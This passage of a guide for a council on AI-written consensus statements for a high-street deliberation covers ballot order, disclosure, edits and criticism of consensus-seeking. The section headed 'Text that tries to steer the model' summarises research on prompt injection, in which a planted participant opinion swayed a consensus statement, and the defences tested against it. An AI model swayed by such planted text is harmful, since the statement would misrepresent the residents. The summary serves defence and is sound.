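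Experimenters routinely guard against order effects. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomised which text people saw first and didn't tell them how each had been written. When Low and colleagues used AI judges to compare statements, they showed each pair in both orders and ignored verdicts that changed with the order. These were tests of individual texts, and neither team reports how much order would influence a group's vote. Changing the order is so easy that the council should do it anyway. It could print five different ballot sheets, each starting with a different version and continuing in the same rotation. If twenty residents get each sheet, every version appears in every position equally often.

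### Authorship, edits and "none of these"

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written their group statements. Evidence on whether this knowledge matters comes from one-to-one conversations. Li and colleagues cite a study in which talking with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human, but this doesn't show whether telling them would have weakened the effect. The better argument for disclosure is accountability. A note such as "An AI wrote this from thirty residents' statements, and 26 of them approved it" lets readers see where the text came from and check the claim.

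Allowing edits is also sensible, but experience with Habermolt suggests that few people will use an edit button unprompted. The council should ask each resident for one correction, much as everyone using the Habermas Machine was asked for a critique.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Everyone would get at least three challenges per round, and members of smaller groups would get more. His example formula is 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the group's share of the participants. Each of the sixty would get 3.8 challenges and each of the ten would get 4.8, a difference of just one. He presents this as a design to be tested.

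Edits can also undo earlier checks. If supporters of closure could rewrite the version for the thirty, it might no longer state the thirty's view. The people whose view a version states should approve any change to it, and the council should finalize the wording before the final vote.

The ballot also needs a "none of these" option, because a choice between texts shows only which one people prefer, not whether they accept it. Residents should mark draft compromises as acceptable or not for the same reason. Ashkinaze and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which show that the focus groups' texts beat a baseline but not that the texts were good. The council should decide beforehand whether a win for "none of these" leads to another round of revision or to publishing the disagreement.

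### Text that tries to steer the model

If a model reads residents' opinions, critiques or edits, some people may write text meant to manipulate it. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested this risk on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine's data by replacing one participant's opinion with text designed to sway the consensus statement. All three models tested were vulnerable, especially when the group was almost evenly divided. These were small models, which are cheap to run but may be easier to mislead than the strongest current ones.

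They then combined three defences:

- A safety model looked for manipulative submissions and removed them. It caught 99.3% of the test attacks and flagged no genuine opinions.
- Another model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, so that the model writing the consensus never saw the original wording.
- Further training rewarded the writing model for following the overall balance of opinion.

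Together, these greatly reduced the failures when the group clearly leaned one way. The researchers warn that attackers who know about a filter can adapt to it, and that reducing opinions to lists can lose nuance or introduce errors.

With a hundred residents, an officer can read every submission and check the finished text against the submissions. If the software flags a submission, she should read it before removing it and give the writer a chance to resubmit. A final vote by residents adds some protection, since a manipulated statement would still need their approval.

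### Should the group be looking for agreement?

The strongest criticism of AI-written compromises concerns their purpose. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, judges the Habermas Machine by Habermas's own theory. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether it is morally inclusive and what idea of rationality it assumes. He connects these doubts to people's autonomy in practical decisions.

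Zaghouani sets out the objection from Habermas's theory more fully. On this reading, Habermas thought people need some existing consensus to reason together at all, but he did not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. A system that searches for the text most people will endorse may therefore reach agreement without the reasoning that is supposed to justify it. For instance, all hundred residents could accept closure with exemptions without any supporter of closure having to answer the shopkeeper who fears for her trade.

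Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the process as well as the goal. Participants write and rate opinions alone, and never have to respond to one another. A language model, not the participants, suggested the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. He also argues that publicising a socially beneficial use of AI serves Google's commercial interests. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the experiments' statistical findings but argues that the designers' view of deliberation is too simple, and that widespread use of the system could undermine some of deliberation's benefits.

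Zaghouani summarises other critics, who say that such tools depoliticise decisions. In their view, the tools treat a conflict between people with different interests as a technical problem and replace political action with an optimised text. On the high street, a traders' association might bargain, protest or campaign for new councillors, but a system that takes in only individual opinions leaves out all of these actions.

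The system's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, answer some of these points. They say that the Habermas Machine is meant only for finding common ground, and that human moderators or other systems could run the live discussion. They also argue that organisers can see its voting rule and could change it to give minorities more weight. They concede that a language model's opacity can undermine legitimacy, and want fairness built into the design and monitored continuously. In their view, the main benefit is that mediation can be quick, fair and open to many people.

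Gudiño and colleagues cite a project on Israeli-Palestinian peace dialogues in which language models cut the time needed from months to hours. Between 84% and 96% of participants agreed with statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages.

The designers' first reply is reasonable, but it leaves the organiser responsible for everything the tool omits. A council that used only the Habermas Machine would get the private process that Palomo Hernández describes. An adjustable voting rule also doesn't help residents who think the council has asked the wrong question.

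Some evidence suggests that private exchanges with AI differ from discussion between people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk individually to one of six models, most of them about policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered. Average opinions shifted in directions similar to those in the polls. But the polls had also brought participants' opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the conversations with AI did neither. Opinions spread out slightly, although not significantly more than among people who had talked to a model about travel. However, members of the Habermas Machine's groups did move closer together without talking to one another, so discussion isn't always necessary for agreement. Their agreement doesn't show that they understood one another better.

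Searching for agreement can also produce vague texts. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement for ten Habermolt deliberations. Two AI judges found that the website's own method represented the agents' opinions best, but rated it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on it. A statement written with a single prompt asking for specific proposals scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well this statement represented the agents. Counting only clear verdicts, one judge preferred it to a plain summary for 26% of agents and the other for 87%. It may therefore be possible to write a specific statement that people still recognise as their view, but only real participants can confirm this.

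The critics' arguments are strongest against making a compromise the only possible result. When the compromise is on a slate with the positions it combines, residents can compare them and reject it. They can also discuss the versions face to face, which answers much of Palomo Hernández's objection. The council still controls the question and the timetable, so it should let residents propose changes to both.

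### Reporting disagreement as a result

Some systems don't require an agreement at the end. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they designed around needs expressed by United Nations stakeholders. A model takes a description of a policy problem, proposes a list of affected groups and creates a persona with its own values for each. The personas then make proposals and object to one another's. Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and a persona that doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. A proposal survives only if the arguments against it have been resolved.

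If the personas can't agree, the system reports the disagreement as a finding and gives the reasons for each position. It then assesses the proposals by several standards, such as different ethical traditions or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. For the high street, the system might report that one side puts disabled residents' access first, the other puts air quality first, and no proposal satisfied both. A councillor would find that more useful than a bland statement of shared hopes.

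Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe the system and three ways of using it, but give no results showing that its reports are accurate or improve decisions. They say its output is not a consultation with the population and that experts should interpret it. The council can use the same format to report what the hundred residents said. For each unresolved point, the report would list the competing positions, the reasons for them and how many people hold each one.

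### A checklist for the organiser

1. Publish the question, the voting rule and the consequences of a "none of these" result before showing anyone the versions.
2. Ask residents what they think, what they are assuming and how an opponent might reason.
3. Name each version after its proposal, say that an AI wrote it and who approved it, and vary the order.
4. Collect private ratings, then show the level of support for each position.
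5. Let people discuss the versions with one another, and make sure that every table hears the views of absent minorities.
6. If an AI summarises the discussion, have a person check that it hasn't favoured one proposal.
7. Ask everyone for a correction, let the people a version speaks for approve any changes, and then fix the wording.
8. Have a person review any submission that the software flags as manipulative.
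9. Count only votes that residents have cast or approved themselves, and publish the remaining disagreements with the result.
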